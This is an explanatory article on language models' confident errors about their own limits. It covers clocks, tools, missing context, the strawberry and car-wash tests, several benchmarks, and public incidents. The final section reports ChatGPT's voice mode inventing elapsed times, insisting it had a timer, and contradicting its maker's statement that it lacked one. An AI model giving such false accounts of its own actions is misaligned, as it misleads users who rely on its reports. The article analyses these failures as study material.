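# Confident errors by language models about their own limits

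## The pattern and the terms needed to describe it

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes answer with confidence when they have no means of knowing the answer. Some of these errors concern what the model itself can perceive, what it can do or what it has learned. A question is *limit-dependent* if its correct answer depends on any of these. For example, "What is in the photo I just sent?" is limit-dependent because the correct answer depends on whether the model received a photo, while "At what temperature does water boil?" is not.

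An invented case shows the pattern. A cook lowers an egg into boiling water and asks a chat assistant to time six minutes. The assistant agrees. The cook washes a pan, comes back and asks how long it has been. The assistant has no clock, and nothing in the conversation records when either message arrived. It replies that four minutes and ten seconds have passed. (A voice assistant has done much the same with a run.)

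The assistant could have given four sound replies, depending on the circumstances. If the cook had mentioned that the egg went in at 8:02 and that it was now 8:06, the assistant could have answered the question. If the product included a timer, it could have started one at the first request. It could have asked the cook to read the kitchen clock. Or it could have said that it cannot measure time and suggested the timer on the cook's phone. Its actual reply was unsound even if the figure was right, because the figure was not based on any measurement.

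A system may make this error because it lacks the information that it has no clock, because it has that information but fails to use it, or because its training rewarded answers of the expected form regardless of the facts. More than one of these explanations can be true, and telling them apart requires some understanding of how the system produces its reply.

### How a model writes, and what it has to work with

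A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes the basic process. The model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and uses the vectors so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. During training, software compares that prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable in that context. To write a reply, the system picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Developers then train the model further, with much of this training based on ratings of whole answers. This changes which replies are probable, but the system still generates them one token at a time. No step in this process uses a clock. The system can still produce "Four minutes and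 ten seconds" in a conversation about timing an egg, because those words are a likely continuation.

Information reaches the loop from two places. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users from Claude's developer, Anthropic, separates *parametric memory*, meaning facts that training left in the parameters, from context, meaning the text in front of the model now. That text is held in the *context window*, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as everything the model can refer to while writing, including the reply itself, and compares to working memory. Current flagship Claude models can hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*, and the product sends the whole window again at every turn. The model computes nothing between turns, so the text is the same after a pause of a second or an hour unless the product adds the time.

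Products can supply such information in a *system prompt*, a block of standing text that most of them place before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* confirms that the Claude apps do this in every conversation, that chats with web search turned on use different versions, and that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, the interface through which other developers build on the model. A good deal of what a model can correctly report about itself comes from the system prompt. In the prompt published in *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026), Anthropic gives the model its name, a slot for the current date and time, and the end of May 2026 as the limit of its reliable knowledge. The prompt also tells Claude that two other Claude models were suspended in June 2026, and that it knows this only from the notice. It warns, too, that a user may mention a file they forgot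 to upload. Even with this prompt, the model could not time the egg, because a date and time filled in once at the start show when the conversation began but not how long the egg has been in the water.

To do that, the assistant needs a *tool*, a program it can call by writing a request in a set format. The product runs the program and adds the result to the context. *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) lists 23 tools in the Claude chat app, including one that fetches the weather and one that runs computer commands. Willison got the list by asking the model, since Anthropic does not publish the tool descriptions. Outsiders therefore often cannot independently check which tools a model had when it made a claim. A developer who uses the same model through the API decides which tools it gets, and may supply none. In that case, the correct answer to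 "Can you check the weather?" is yes in the app and no in the developer's product, even though the model's parameters are identical. The answer can even change during a conversation, because OpenAI lets developers of voice products update a model's instructions during a session.

Some of the Claude app's tools are hidden until the model searches for them, so the system prompt that Willison quotes allows the model to say "I don't have access to X" only after a search finds nothing. A model that skipped the search could *under-claim*, or deny an ability it has, whereas the egg-timing assistant *over-claims*.

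A product can also give the model a measurement directly. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic inserts a line at the start of a conversation giving the total token budget, and another after each tool call showing how many tokens have been used and how many are left.

### Access, ability and knowledge

The egg-timing assistant ran into an *access limit*, which means that something it needed was missing from the conversation. The same happens when a user forgets to attach an image. An *ability limit* is a task that the model cannot perform reliably even when it has all the information it needs. For example, a model may get the product of two forty-digit numbers wrong when it must answer at once, without working or a calculator, or it may miscount the people in a photograph of a crowd. The best-known case for earlier models was counting the letters in a word. A *knowledge limit* is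 a fact that the model did not learn, or that arose after its training data ends. Examples are the name of a village shop's owner in 1987, which may never have appeared in the training text, and the winner of last week's election, which was decided after the training data ends.

Some cases fit the definitions of both an access limit and a knowledge limit. Today's weather is missing from the conversation, and it also arose after training ended. The identity of a country's current president looks similar. Willison records that Anthropic's prompt for Claude Opus 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. According to Willison, the model would otherwise have denied this because it relied on older training data. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Opus 4.7, whose reliable knowledge ran to January 2026. New training had removed that gap, but it can't do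 the same for the weather, because a model's training always ends before the day someone uses it. That is a reason to count the weather as an access limit and the president as a knowledge limit, though a web search would supply either.

Ability limits require a different response from the other two. Asking the user for more information helps when an assistant lacks a photograph, but not when it has the photograph and cannot count the faces in it.

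### Three meanings of "grounding"

People often describe errors like the egg timer as failures of grounding, a word with several established meanings. The oldest of the three relevant here comes from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who asked in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) how symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese/Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to further entries, so the learner never connects the symbols to the things they stand for. Harnad proposed tying elementary symbols to representations derived from the senses.

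Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face a version of this problem with vectors in place of symbols, and that some models can overcome it, particularly those fine-tuned on human feedback. On their account, neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient. Philosophers still dispute this, but the egg example does not depend on the answer. Even if the model's word "minute" refers to minutes as fully as anyone's does, the model has no way to tell how many have passed, just as a fluent speaker in a windowless room cannot tell whether it is raining.

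Psychologists of conversation use "grounding" differently, for the process by which two people establish that they have understood each other well enough for the purpose at hand (Clark and Brennan, 1991, *Grounding in Communication*). In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?" and answers no only after he confirms. Alan's question was not fully asked until both knew she had understood it. Clark and Brennan also observe that speakers try to minimize the two parties' combined work, so a speaker will often give an incomplete description and rely on the listener to ask about it. This matters for assistants because a cook who leaves out the time the egg went in may be counting on the assistant to ask.

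In language technology, "grounding" usually means a link to some available context. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (2021) notes that this context is often a knowledge base, images or the preceding discourse, and argues that the psychologists' definition includes this narrower one. Google's benchmark *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict version. It gave models 1,719 requests, each with a document, and told them to use only that document. Three language models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) judged the replies, and the score averages their verdicts because a model tends to favor its own output. A single informative claim without support in the prompt made the whole reply count as inaccurate, so even a true claim from outside knowledge could make a reply fail. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) kept the same requests and updated the judges.

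From here on, "grounding" means support by evidence, as in this last sense, but the evidence includes the facts of the situation as well as any supplied document. A *grounding failure* is an answer that is not based on the facts of the situation it is about, because the model lacks those facts or does not use them. The extension matters because the benchmark's annotators wrote only requests that the document could satisfy. A model can do well there by using the evidence it is given, even if it never detects when evidence is missing.

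### Working out what the speaker wants

An assistant can have every fact it needs and still answer the wrong question. *Pragmatic inference* means working out what a speaker means from the words, the setting and the speaker's likely purpose, and the standard starting point is the work of the philosopher Paul Grice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) describes his *cooperative principle*, under which speakers should contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that stage. His more specific maxims fall under Quantity (be informative enough, and no more than that), Quality (try to say what is true), Relation ("Be relevant") and Manner (be clear). In his example, one person mentions being low on gas and another replies that there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so the listener infers that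 the speaker thinks it is open. The speaker could cancel the inference by adding "but I don't know whether it is open." An assistant that recommends walking to a car wash has failed at Relation. Critics object that the maxims are too loosely worked out to explain many inferences, and applying the maxims does require some grasp of the other person's purpose. The maxims can also conflict. Giving the cook the number they want would satisfy Quantity but violate Quality, because the assistant has no evidence for one.

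### Confidence and the decision to answer

Suppose the cook asks two assistants without clocks the same ten questions, seven about recipes and three about elapsed time. Both get the recipe questions right and the time questions wrong. Assistant A gives every answer 70% confidence. Assistant B gives each recipe answer 95% and each time answer 65%.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often the answers are right. A states 70% confidence on each of the ten questions and gets 70% right, so it is perfectly calibrated over them. B also gets 70% right but states 86% on average, so it is overconfident by 16 points. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that will succeed than to tasks that will fail. A common measure pairs each right answer with each wrong one, giving 7 × 3 = 21 pairs here, and calculates the fraction of pairs in which the right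 answer has the higher confidence, counting ties as half. B scores 21 out of 21, or 1.0. A ties on every pair and scores 0.5, the same as chance.

*Abstention* means declining to answer, or saying what is missing, instead of guessing. If both assistants abstain whenever their confidence is below 80%, B gives seven right answers and declines the three time questions, while A declines all ten. If the threshold drops to 60%, both answer everything and each makes three errors. A is calibrated, but no threshold helps it because its confidence doesn't distinguish the questions that need a clock from the others. B's confidence levels are less accurate as probabilities but far more useful for deciding when to abstain. A grader who counts only right answers gives B seven points whether or not it abstains on the time questions, which is partly why training can reward guessing.

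Counting only errors has the opposite defect, because an assistant that declines every request makes no errors. Jacovi and colleagues found that vague replies caused the same problem. A model asked why a company's revenue fell could answer that the company "faced challenges" without making an unsupported claim. Jacovi and colleagues therefore had the judges disqualify replies that did not address the request.

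### Errors and lies

The assistant makes an error about the world if it says that a soft-boiled egg needs twenty minutes, and an error about itself if it says that it has been running a timer when it hasn't. A claim to have timed the egg for four minutes and ten seconds can be false even if exactly that much time has passed.

A statement can be false without being a lie. The handout *Grice's System* divides the maxim of Quality into two rules, one against saying what you believe to be false and one against saying "that for which you lack adequate evidence." The assistant's claim to have an egg timer plainly breaks the second rule. It is a lie only if the assistant in some sense represents that it has no timer and claims one anyway to make the cook believe it, and we can't determine that from the wording of the reply.

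In a lesson for users, Anthropic says that wrong information is usually a side effect of missing, incorrect or low-quality context, and that people easily mistake it for an attempt to deceive. This explains how an assistant could give a wrong number of minutes. It explains the claim to have run a timer less well, since the assistant didn't need a clock to say it had none. As a developer, Anthropic also has an obvious interest in this innocent explanation, which needs testing like any other.

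### What different evidence can establish

A recording of an assistant making up a time shows that the error happens in a product people use. Such recordings don't show how often it happens, because people share failures more readily than routine successes. They also rarely show the system prompt or the assistant's tools, so they seldom identify the cause.

Theory can show that a given training objective favors guessing under stated assumptions. Establishing that a particular model guesses for that reason requires empirical evidence.

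In a controlled test, researchers keep the question the same and remove the image, tool or fact. They can then measure rates and attribute a change in the answers to the removal. The rates apply only to the model, prompts and tool setup tested, and may differ in the next release. Any of the three explanations for the egg timer case could also explain a wrong answer in such a test.

Researchers have to look inside a model to tell whether it lacks information or has it but doesn't use it. If they can read from the model's internal activity that no image was provided, even as it describes one, then the model contains that information. Being able to read the information does not show that the model uses it, so they must also alter the activity and see whether the answer changes.

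Testing a remedy gives indirect evidence about the cause of an error. If telling an assistant "you have no clock" stops it from inventing times, this suggests that the missing information mattered, although the line may also work as an instruction to be cautious. A careful trial therefore also includes assistants that do have a clock and counts how often they wrongly deny having one.

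## Earlier examples: counting letters and driving to a car wash

Errors like the egg timer had well-known predecessors. In 2024 people shared examples of language models miscounting the letters in "strawberry," and in early 2026 they shared assistants' bad advice about going to a car wash. In *Tokenisation* and related blog posts, Sebastian Spicker (2026) argued that these errors look alike but have different causes. He says that a model miscounts the r's in "strawberry" because the format of its input hides the letters, that an assistant that recommends the car wash on a rainy day is missing a fact about the weather, and that one that recommends going there on foot has misread the question. His explanations of the letters and the rain hold up fairly well, but his explanation of the walking advice is harder to defend. Several researchers have since tested a version of that case.

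### Letters inside tokens

"Strawberry" contains three r's, but models in 2024 often answered two. Spicker proposes that the cause is how developers divide text into tokens. Most use byte pair encoding, an algorithm that starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighboring symbols that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges that pair into a new symbol. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Common words end up as single tokens and rarer words as several.

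Spicker splits "strawberry" into "str," "aw" and "berry" in his 2024 post, and into "straw" and "berry" in later ones. Different models can split the same word differently. The model receives only a number for each piece, and the number for "berry" doesn't show that the word has two r's. The model can get this right only if it learned the spelling of "berry" from its training text.

Spicker thinks the usual wrong answer, two, comes from counting the r's in "berry" and missing the one in the first part of the word. This explanation fits either split, but he inferred it from the pattern of errors and did not test it. He also reports that models make far fewer errors when the user asks them to spell the word before counting. Spelling the word puts each letter into the context as a separate token, which the models can then count. The models had therefore learned the spelling but did not use it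 when they answered immediately.

### Two clips about a car wash

In the rain case, someone asked a car's built-in assistant, "Should I drive to the car wash today?" The assistant recommended going, because regular washing protects the paint and removes road salt. These reasons were true, but the advice was useless because it was raining. Spicker points out that the question includes nothing about the weather, the forecast or how dirty the car is. The model gave advice that suits most days when people ask. Changing the model's architecture or rewording the prompt could not have supplied the missing facts.

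This explanation assumes that the assistant had no weather data, but the clip doesn't show whether that was true. A car's assistant might have access to a weather service or the car's rain sensor. If this one did, it could have checked the weather but failed to do so.

In the other clip, the user asked only, "Should I drive to the car wash?" The assistant recommended walking, saying it was healthier and better for the environment and would take just fifteen minutes. Spicker argues that the user wanted to know whether this was a good time to wash the car, and that the word "drive" was incidental, just as "I ran to the store" does not invite comments on running technique. He classes the reply as a failure of pragmatic inference, specifically a violation of Grice's maxim of Relation. He adds that building the maxims into a model would not obviously help, because identifying a relevant reply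 first requires knowing what the speaker wants.

A simpler explanation is that the assistant may have understood that the user wanted a clean car but overlooked that the car has to be at the car wash. Both explanations fit the wording in the clip, but a more famous version of the question helps tell them apart.

### "Should I walk or drive?"

On February 15, 2026, a Mastodon user called Kévin told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away. He then asked, "Should I walk or drive?" *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking. In this version, the user gives the purpose of the trip and asks directly about transport, so the assistants addressed the right question, but their answer was wrong because walking would leave the car at home.

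Wunderlich (2026), in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, repeated the question on a larger scale for Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single call, 11 of the 53 chose "drive." Over ten further calls, 33 never chose "drive," and only five chose it every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models.

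The single call was misleading in some cases. Perplexity's Sonar answered "drive" at first and then "walk" ten times in a row. The reason it gave for driving was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. The later answers repeated this argument but recommended walking.

Opper also had the polling company Rapidata put the forced choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% chose "drive." Seven models scored higher. The comparison is loose because the human figure is the share of people who answered correctly when asked once, while a model's score shows how consistently one system answers correctly.

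Some of the wrong replies are hard to explain as misreadings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noted that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, then chose "walk." Claude Opus 4.5 advised the user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Both models evidently identified the goal of washing the car but failed to account for where the car was. A missed physical constraint is therefore the better explanation for this version of the question.

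### Facts in the prompt and a stated task

Heejin Jo, an independent researcher, tested which system prompts would correct the error by asking Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times under each of six prompts, with the distance set at 100 meters. With no system prompt, the model never recommended driving. Telling it to act as an expert adviser made no difference.

Jo then added to the adviser prompt that the user was named Sarah, that she was at home, and that her 2022 Honda Civic was in the driveway. The model now recommended driving in 6 of 20 runs. In a separate condition, Jo left out these facts and told the model to set out the Situation, Task, Action and Result in that order. It then recommended driving in 17 of 20 runs. With both the facts and the instruction, it did so in 19 of 20.

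The task step seems to be the one that matters. In all 17 correct replies, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash, and in the three wrong ones it described the task as getting the person there. As with spelling out "strawberry," the model wrote down something it could already work out, and the rest of its reply followed from that text. The replies to Jo's follow-up question fit this explanation. When asked how the car would get washed if the user walked, the model with no system prompt corrected itself in 95% of cases. Jo acknowledges that the question gives away most of the answer, but it adds no new fact about the car. Wunderlich had concluded that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to models that never chose it. Sonnet 4.5 was one of those models, so his conclusion is wrong for at least that one.

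The improvement depended on the rest of the prompt. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, put the same four-step instruction into the system prompt of InterviewMate, a product that coaches people during job interviews. That prompt had grown to more than 60 lines. In a ten-line prompt, the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 20 runs and in all 100 runs of a repeat test. In the long prompt, it answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and in 6 of 20 with another.

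Jo blames lines such as "Lead with specifics," which may push the model to give its conclusion before it has reasoned. In one manual trial, the reply began "Short answer: Walk," worked through the four steps, mentioned that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But few replies in the main experiment followed this pattern, and only 7 of the 40 under the long prompt mentioned the need to bring the car. Jo also never removed the suspect lines to see whether performance recovered, and the long prompt differed in other ways, such as telling the model to play a job candidate. The experiment shows that a fix that works alone can fail inside a real product, but it does not establish why.

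### Distance against the need for the car

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how much the need for the car affects the answer. They used seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, so they could read the exact probability of each answer. They asked the question, added the word "Final:" and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. Their score is the logarithm of the probability of "walk" divided by the probability of "drive." A positive score means "walk" is more likely, and a score of +4.9 means it is about 130 times as likely.

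They then varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers, both for the car wash and for a trip to get coffee, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. A model that treated the need for the car as decisive would favor driving to the car wash at every distance. None of the seven clearly worked that way. In all of them, the score for the car wash fell with distance much as the score for coffee did, but it started lower. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored +8.4 for coffee at 10 meters and +4.9 for the car wash. The purpose of the trip made walking less likely, but this model still favored walking to the car wash until the distance reached 2 kilometers.

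The average gap between the two curves ranged from 2.0 to 10.1 points across the seven models. Li and colleagues describe the gap as roughly constant within each model and conclude that the constraint shifts the decision but does not control it.

Six models recommended walking at 100 meters. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving for all six wordings of the question, but its curve had the same shape as the others. It barely favored walking even for coffee 10 meters away, where its score was +0.9, so a small shift was enough to produce the right answer. In a broader test by the same researchers, it answered only 31.7% of questions of the car wash type correctly, the second-lowest score of 14 models.

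Calling the gap "roughly constant" overstates its consistency for some of the models. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was 8.8 points at 10 meters but averaged 4.9. Part of the gap may also come from the word "car," which appears in the car wash questions but not in the coffee questions, and which could make "drive" more likely by association alone. The researchers also read off the answer immediately, so the models had no chance to reason first.

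The broader test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), covers 142 everyday scenarios in which an obvious cue, such as a short distance, conflicts with an unstated requirement. In a *presence* constraint, something has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. In other scenarios, the method can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot, or the shop doesn't offer the service. The 14 models averaged 61.5% on presence constraints, the hardest kind for 12 of them, and between 82% and 93% on the other kinds. The car wash question therefore exposes a fairly specific weakness, so its failure rate is a poor guide to how models handle unstated requirements in general.

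### Why one right answer is not enough

A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be at the car wash, or because it has learned that driving is the safe recommendation for this kind of question. Both reasons lead to the same answer, but we can distinguish them by asking whether to walk to the car wash to buy a gift card, which doesn't require the car. A model that answered "drive" for the first reason will now recommend walking, while a model with a cautious default will still recommend driving.

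Li and colleagues built a second benchmark, CORE-100, around this idea. It has 100 pairs of questions that differ by a small edit. In the *active* version the hidden requirement applies, and in the *removed* version it does not. Five people judged each version of every candidate scenario, and the researchers kept a pair only if at least four of the five agreed on the answer to each version and the edit reversed that answer. They then compared how often a model chose the option that the requirement calls for:

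S = p<sub>A</sub> − p<sub>R</sub>

Here p<sub>A</sub> is the share of answers with that option in the active version, and p<sub>R</sub> is the corresponding share in the removed version. The result, S, is the model's *selectivity*.

In one pair, the edit changes "couch" to "lamp." Suppose a model must choose between carrying the item and using a van, and answers each version seven times, as the models in the study did. If it chooses the van all seven times for the couch and twice for the lamp, p<sub>A</sub> is 1, p<sub>R</sub> is 2/7, or about 0.29, and S is about 0.71. For a model that always chooses the van, p<sub>A</sub> and p<sub>R</sub> are both 1, so S is 0. Both models would get full marks on a test that included only the couch.

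All ten models the researchers tested erred more often by applying a requirement that was absent than by missing one that was present. The table shows four of them alongside the human judges.

| | p<sub>A</sub> | p<sub>R</sub> | S (before rounding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
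| Human judges | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the active questions but came fourth on selectivity. The human scores are somewhat inflated because the same judgments were used to choose which pairs entered the benchmark.

Presence constraints were again the exception. Models still often missed them when they applied, with an average p<sub>A</sub> of 0.73, compared with at least 0.92 for every other kind of constraint. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

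Jo tested only the version in which driving is correct, so the 85% does not show whether the model would still recommend walking to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues tried three reasoning instructions on four models, including one to break the goal into steps, which resembles Jo's instruction. Only one of the twelve combinations reliably improved selectivity, and by just 0.04. The instructions may still help on questions of the car wash type, since most CORE-100 questions do not involve presence and three of the four models already did well on the active versions.

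Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised its score on HOB by nine points but lowered its selectivity on CORE-100 by 0.04, which illustrates the problem with one-sided tests. The two benchmarks differ in several ways, so the cautious default may not explain the whole disagreement.

The default can also affect grading. When Li and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as a judge and told it the hidden requirement, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed versions as wrong. Without that information, it made no mistakes.

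### Distracting numbers

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (July 2026), Wu, Xue and colleagues asked whether models lack the relevant common sense or have it but fail to apply it. Their benchmark, SaliTrap, contains 1,145 requests to plan or calculate something impossible, padded with numbers that could prompt a calculation. One involves carrying water in a slotted spoon, and another buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. A model passes if it points out the problem and does not carry out the request.

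The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, passed 54.8% of the requests, and eight models passed fewer than 30%. Models did worse on requests with more numbers. These rates are not estimates of how often such errors happen in ordinary use, because the researchers chose and rewrote the requests to make models fail.

Models sometimes noticed that a request was impossible and carried it out anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this 86% of the time when it recognized the problem, but that figure excludes clean passes, in which the model recognized the problem at once and declined. Clean passes made up 27.1% of all requests, and GLM-5.1 noticed the problem but complied on another 44.0%. With clean passes included, it complied on about 62% of the requests where it saw the problem, which is still a large share.

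The researchers then took the cases in which four of the models had noticed the problem but complied, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. More than 90% of the answers were now correct. They conclude that the models have the knowledge and that the wording of the task suppresses it. This conclusion is sound for these cases but not very surprising, since the models had already shown that they saw the problem. The experiment did not cover the requests where a model complied without noticing the problem, which made up 29% to 60% of the total, depending on the model.

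Telling two models to check first whether a request was feasible raised both models' pass rates. But every request in SaliTrap is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether the instructions improved the models' judgment or just made them object more often.

### How newer models do

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 newer models in November 2026 on 544 questions that most people find easy. They wrote the questions in groups of four close variants and kept only questions that at least one model on a panel of mostly older models got wrong. The models had no tools. On a single try, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.4%.

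Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, the probability that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. Wunderlich had found the same kind of inconsistency in repeated runs.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misjudging an image. In 8%, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle without accounting for a changed detail. This resembles the car wash error, in which the model answers a familiar question about short distances. An AI judge assigned these labels, so the shares are approximate.

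The results also fit Spicker's account of letter counting. The benchmark has a category that combines arithmetic with tasks such as reversing or editing strings of letters. In this category, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on the strict measure when it reasoned at length, but 55.1% when it reasoned briefly. On questions about images, the difference was three points. Written reasoning lets a model spell out a word before working on its letters, but it helps much less when the model has misread a picture.

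Humanity's First Exam does not show whether newer models still miss presence constraints, because none of its 20 categories isolates them and only 28 of its 544 questions test physical common sense or implied meaning. Asking new models the original car wash question would not show this either. Marina Danilevsky, a researcher quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think it*, says the example no longer works because models have learned it from Reddit.

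### Whether the question is ambiguous

Some people who saw the viral posts blamed the question, saying the user might want to walk over first to check the line, or the car might already be there. Danilevsky similarly says that nobody should be surprised when a model misjudges a deliberately unclear question. She and her colleague Chris Hay also doubt that assistants should respond by asking what the user means, because people would soon find that annoying.

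The human results partly support this objection. More than a quarter of the people in Rapidata's poll chose "walk." The car wash scenario is also the best-known question of this kind, but Li and colleagues left it out of CORE-100, the most careful benchmark, because it failed validation by human judges even after a rewrite. Their log does not record whether the judges disagreed about the answer or objected to something else, such as unnatural wording.

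Ambiguity does not explain the models' errors, though. According to Wunderlich, the models that chose "walk" gave the short distance and the fuel saved as reasons. They did not say that the car was already there or that the user should check the line. The models also did badly on the presence questions that passed validation, where nearly all the human judges agreed. Only 47% of GPT-5.4's answers to those questions were correct.

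Hay offers another explanation, that the failing models are usually small or have their reasoning mode switched off. Wunderlich's results partly support this. Grok 4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, and Sonar Reasoning Pro never was.

### What these cases share with limit-dependent questions

The questions about "strawberry" and the car wash are not limit-dependent, because the word has three r's and the car has to be at the car wash regardless of which model answers. This is true even though an ability limit causes the error about letters. The rain case is the only one of the three in which the right reply depends on what the model lacks. If two identical models ran in the same car and only one received weather data, that one should advise waiting for a dry day, and the other should say that it cannot see the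 weather.

Another of Spicker's examples is a borderline case. When users ask for a seahorse emoji, models often produce a fish or a horse, and rarely explain that no seahorse emoji exists. Spicker thinks the model is failing to recognize the limits of its own output vocabulary. But Unicode, the standard that defines all emoji, doesn't include a seahorse, so "there isn't one" is the correct answer for any model or person.

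In each case, the model gives the kind of fluent reply that usually follows such a question. The car wash experiments also show that supplying a missing fact may not be enough. With the car's location in its prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still failed to recommend driving in 14 of 20 runs. Similarly, an assistant told in its system prompt that it has no clock might still invent a time for the egg.

Similarly, an assistant that always gives the cautious reply "I can't see a photo" would get a perfect score on a test where every photo is missing.

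## False claims about themselves by assistants in public use

The egg timer case is invented, but it closely follows a real one. In 2026 a TikTok creator known as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode to time him while he ran a mile, then told it to stop a few seconds later. According to The Mary Sue's *TikTok Fact-Checks ChatGPT About Its Timer Feature*, ChatGPT gave him a time of ten minutes and twelve seconds.

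Landymore quotes the rest of the exchange in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He's Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*. When Husk objected that he had run for only a few seconds, ChatGPT promised that it was giving him "the real time" and hadn't sneaked in any extra seconds. Husk then told ChatGPT it was okay to admit if it couldn't do this. It replied that he was welcome to double-check, but it was doing its best. He asked whether it had really got ten minutes, and it answered "Yup!"

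Husk's offer makes this exchange more informative than most. A model trained to please its users might avoid admitting a limit, but this model didn't admit one even though Husk had made it clear that the admission would be welcome.

### Altman's reply and the second run

Laurie Segall, host of the podcast *Mostly Human*, showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and asked whether he needed to show it to his product team. "No, no, that's a known issue," he replied, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer*. He guessed that it would take "maybe another year" before something like that worked well. Landymore also quotes Altman's explanation that the voice model doesn't have the tools to start a timer.

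Altman confirmed that the model had run into an access limit and that OpenAI knew about it, which outsiders usually have to guess. But, as with the egg timer, the missing tool does not explain why the model claimed to have one. Outsiders haven't seen the system prompt, so they can't tell whether OpenAI had told the model that it had no timer. Altman estimated that a working timer would take a year, but he gave no date for the separate fix of getting the model to decline the request.

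Husk then got ChatGPT to confirm that it could keep time, which it called "just a basic part of what I can do," and played it the clip of Altman. It replied that some voice models might not have the capability, "but I do." When Husk pressed it, it said that it definitely did. He asked it to time another mile and said almost at once that he had finished. ChatGPT gave him a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

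By then the conversation included the correct information from Altman, the head of the company that made the model, so missing information can't fully explain the second invented time. But ChatGPT had to infer that "that voice model" referred to itself, and it replied as if Altman were describing a different model. Its earlier claim to have a timer was also part of the conversation, which made another such claim more likely.

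Similar errors have occurred outside Husk's videos. For Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT makes this glaring mistake with total confidence*, Amanda Caswell told ChatGPT Voice that she was baking cookies and asked for a ten-minute timer. It said it had started one and would let her know when the time was up. Thirty minutes later she had heard nothing, and when she questioned it, ChatGPT assured her it had timed the ten minutes perfectly. Gizmodo adds that when people have asked the text version how long a conversation has lasted, it has given durations that seem to be invented.

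### Whether newer voice models can keep time

OpenAI has released new voice models since then, starting with GPT-Realtime-2 in May 2026. The Manila Times' *OpenAI unveils three audio models for real-time voice tasks* (2026) describes it as a product for developers who build their own voice agents. Whether an agent built on it can run a timer depends largely on whether the developer supplies one. The release did not replace the model in ChatGPT's own voice mode. According to Willison (2026), that model still dated from the era of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in 2024.

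That changed on July 8, when OpenAI introduced GPT-Live. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that in the older system, the large model started work on a stretch of audio only after a small program called a turn detector decided that the user had finished speaking. Husk's "start" and "stop" would have reached the model as separate pieces, probably with no record of the gap between them. GPT-Live receives audio continuously, including during silences, so the amount of audio that has arrived is evidence of how much time has passed. The older model seems to have lacked that evidence.

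OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) that continuous processing lets the model "maintain a better sense of time." The phrase appears beside mentions of natural back-and-forth and live translation, so it may refer only to the rhythm of conversation. A model with evidence of elapsed time could still misjudge it, and models have made errors in tests that ask them to estimate durations. In a long call, the system may also compact earlier conversation to save space, which could discard some of that evidence.

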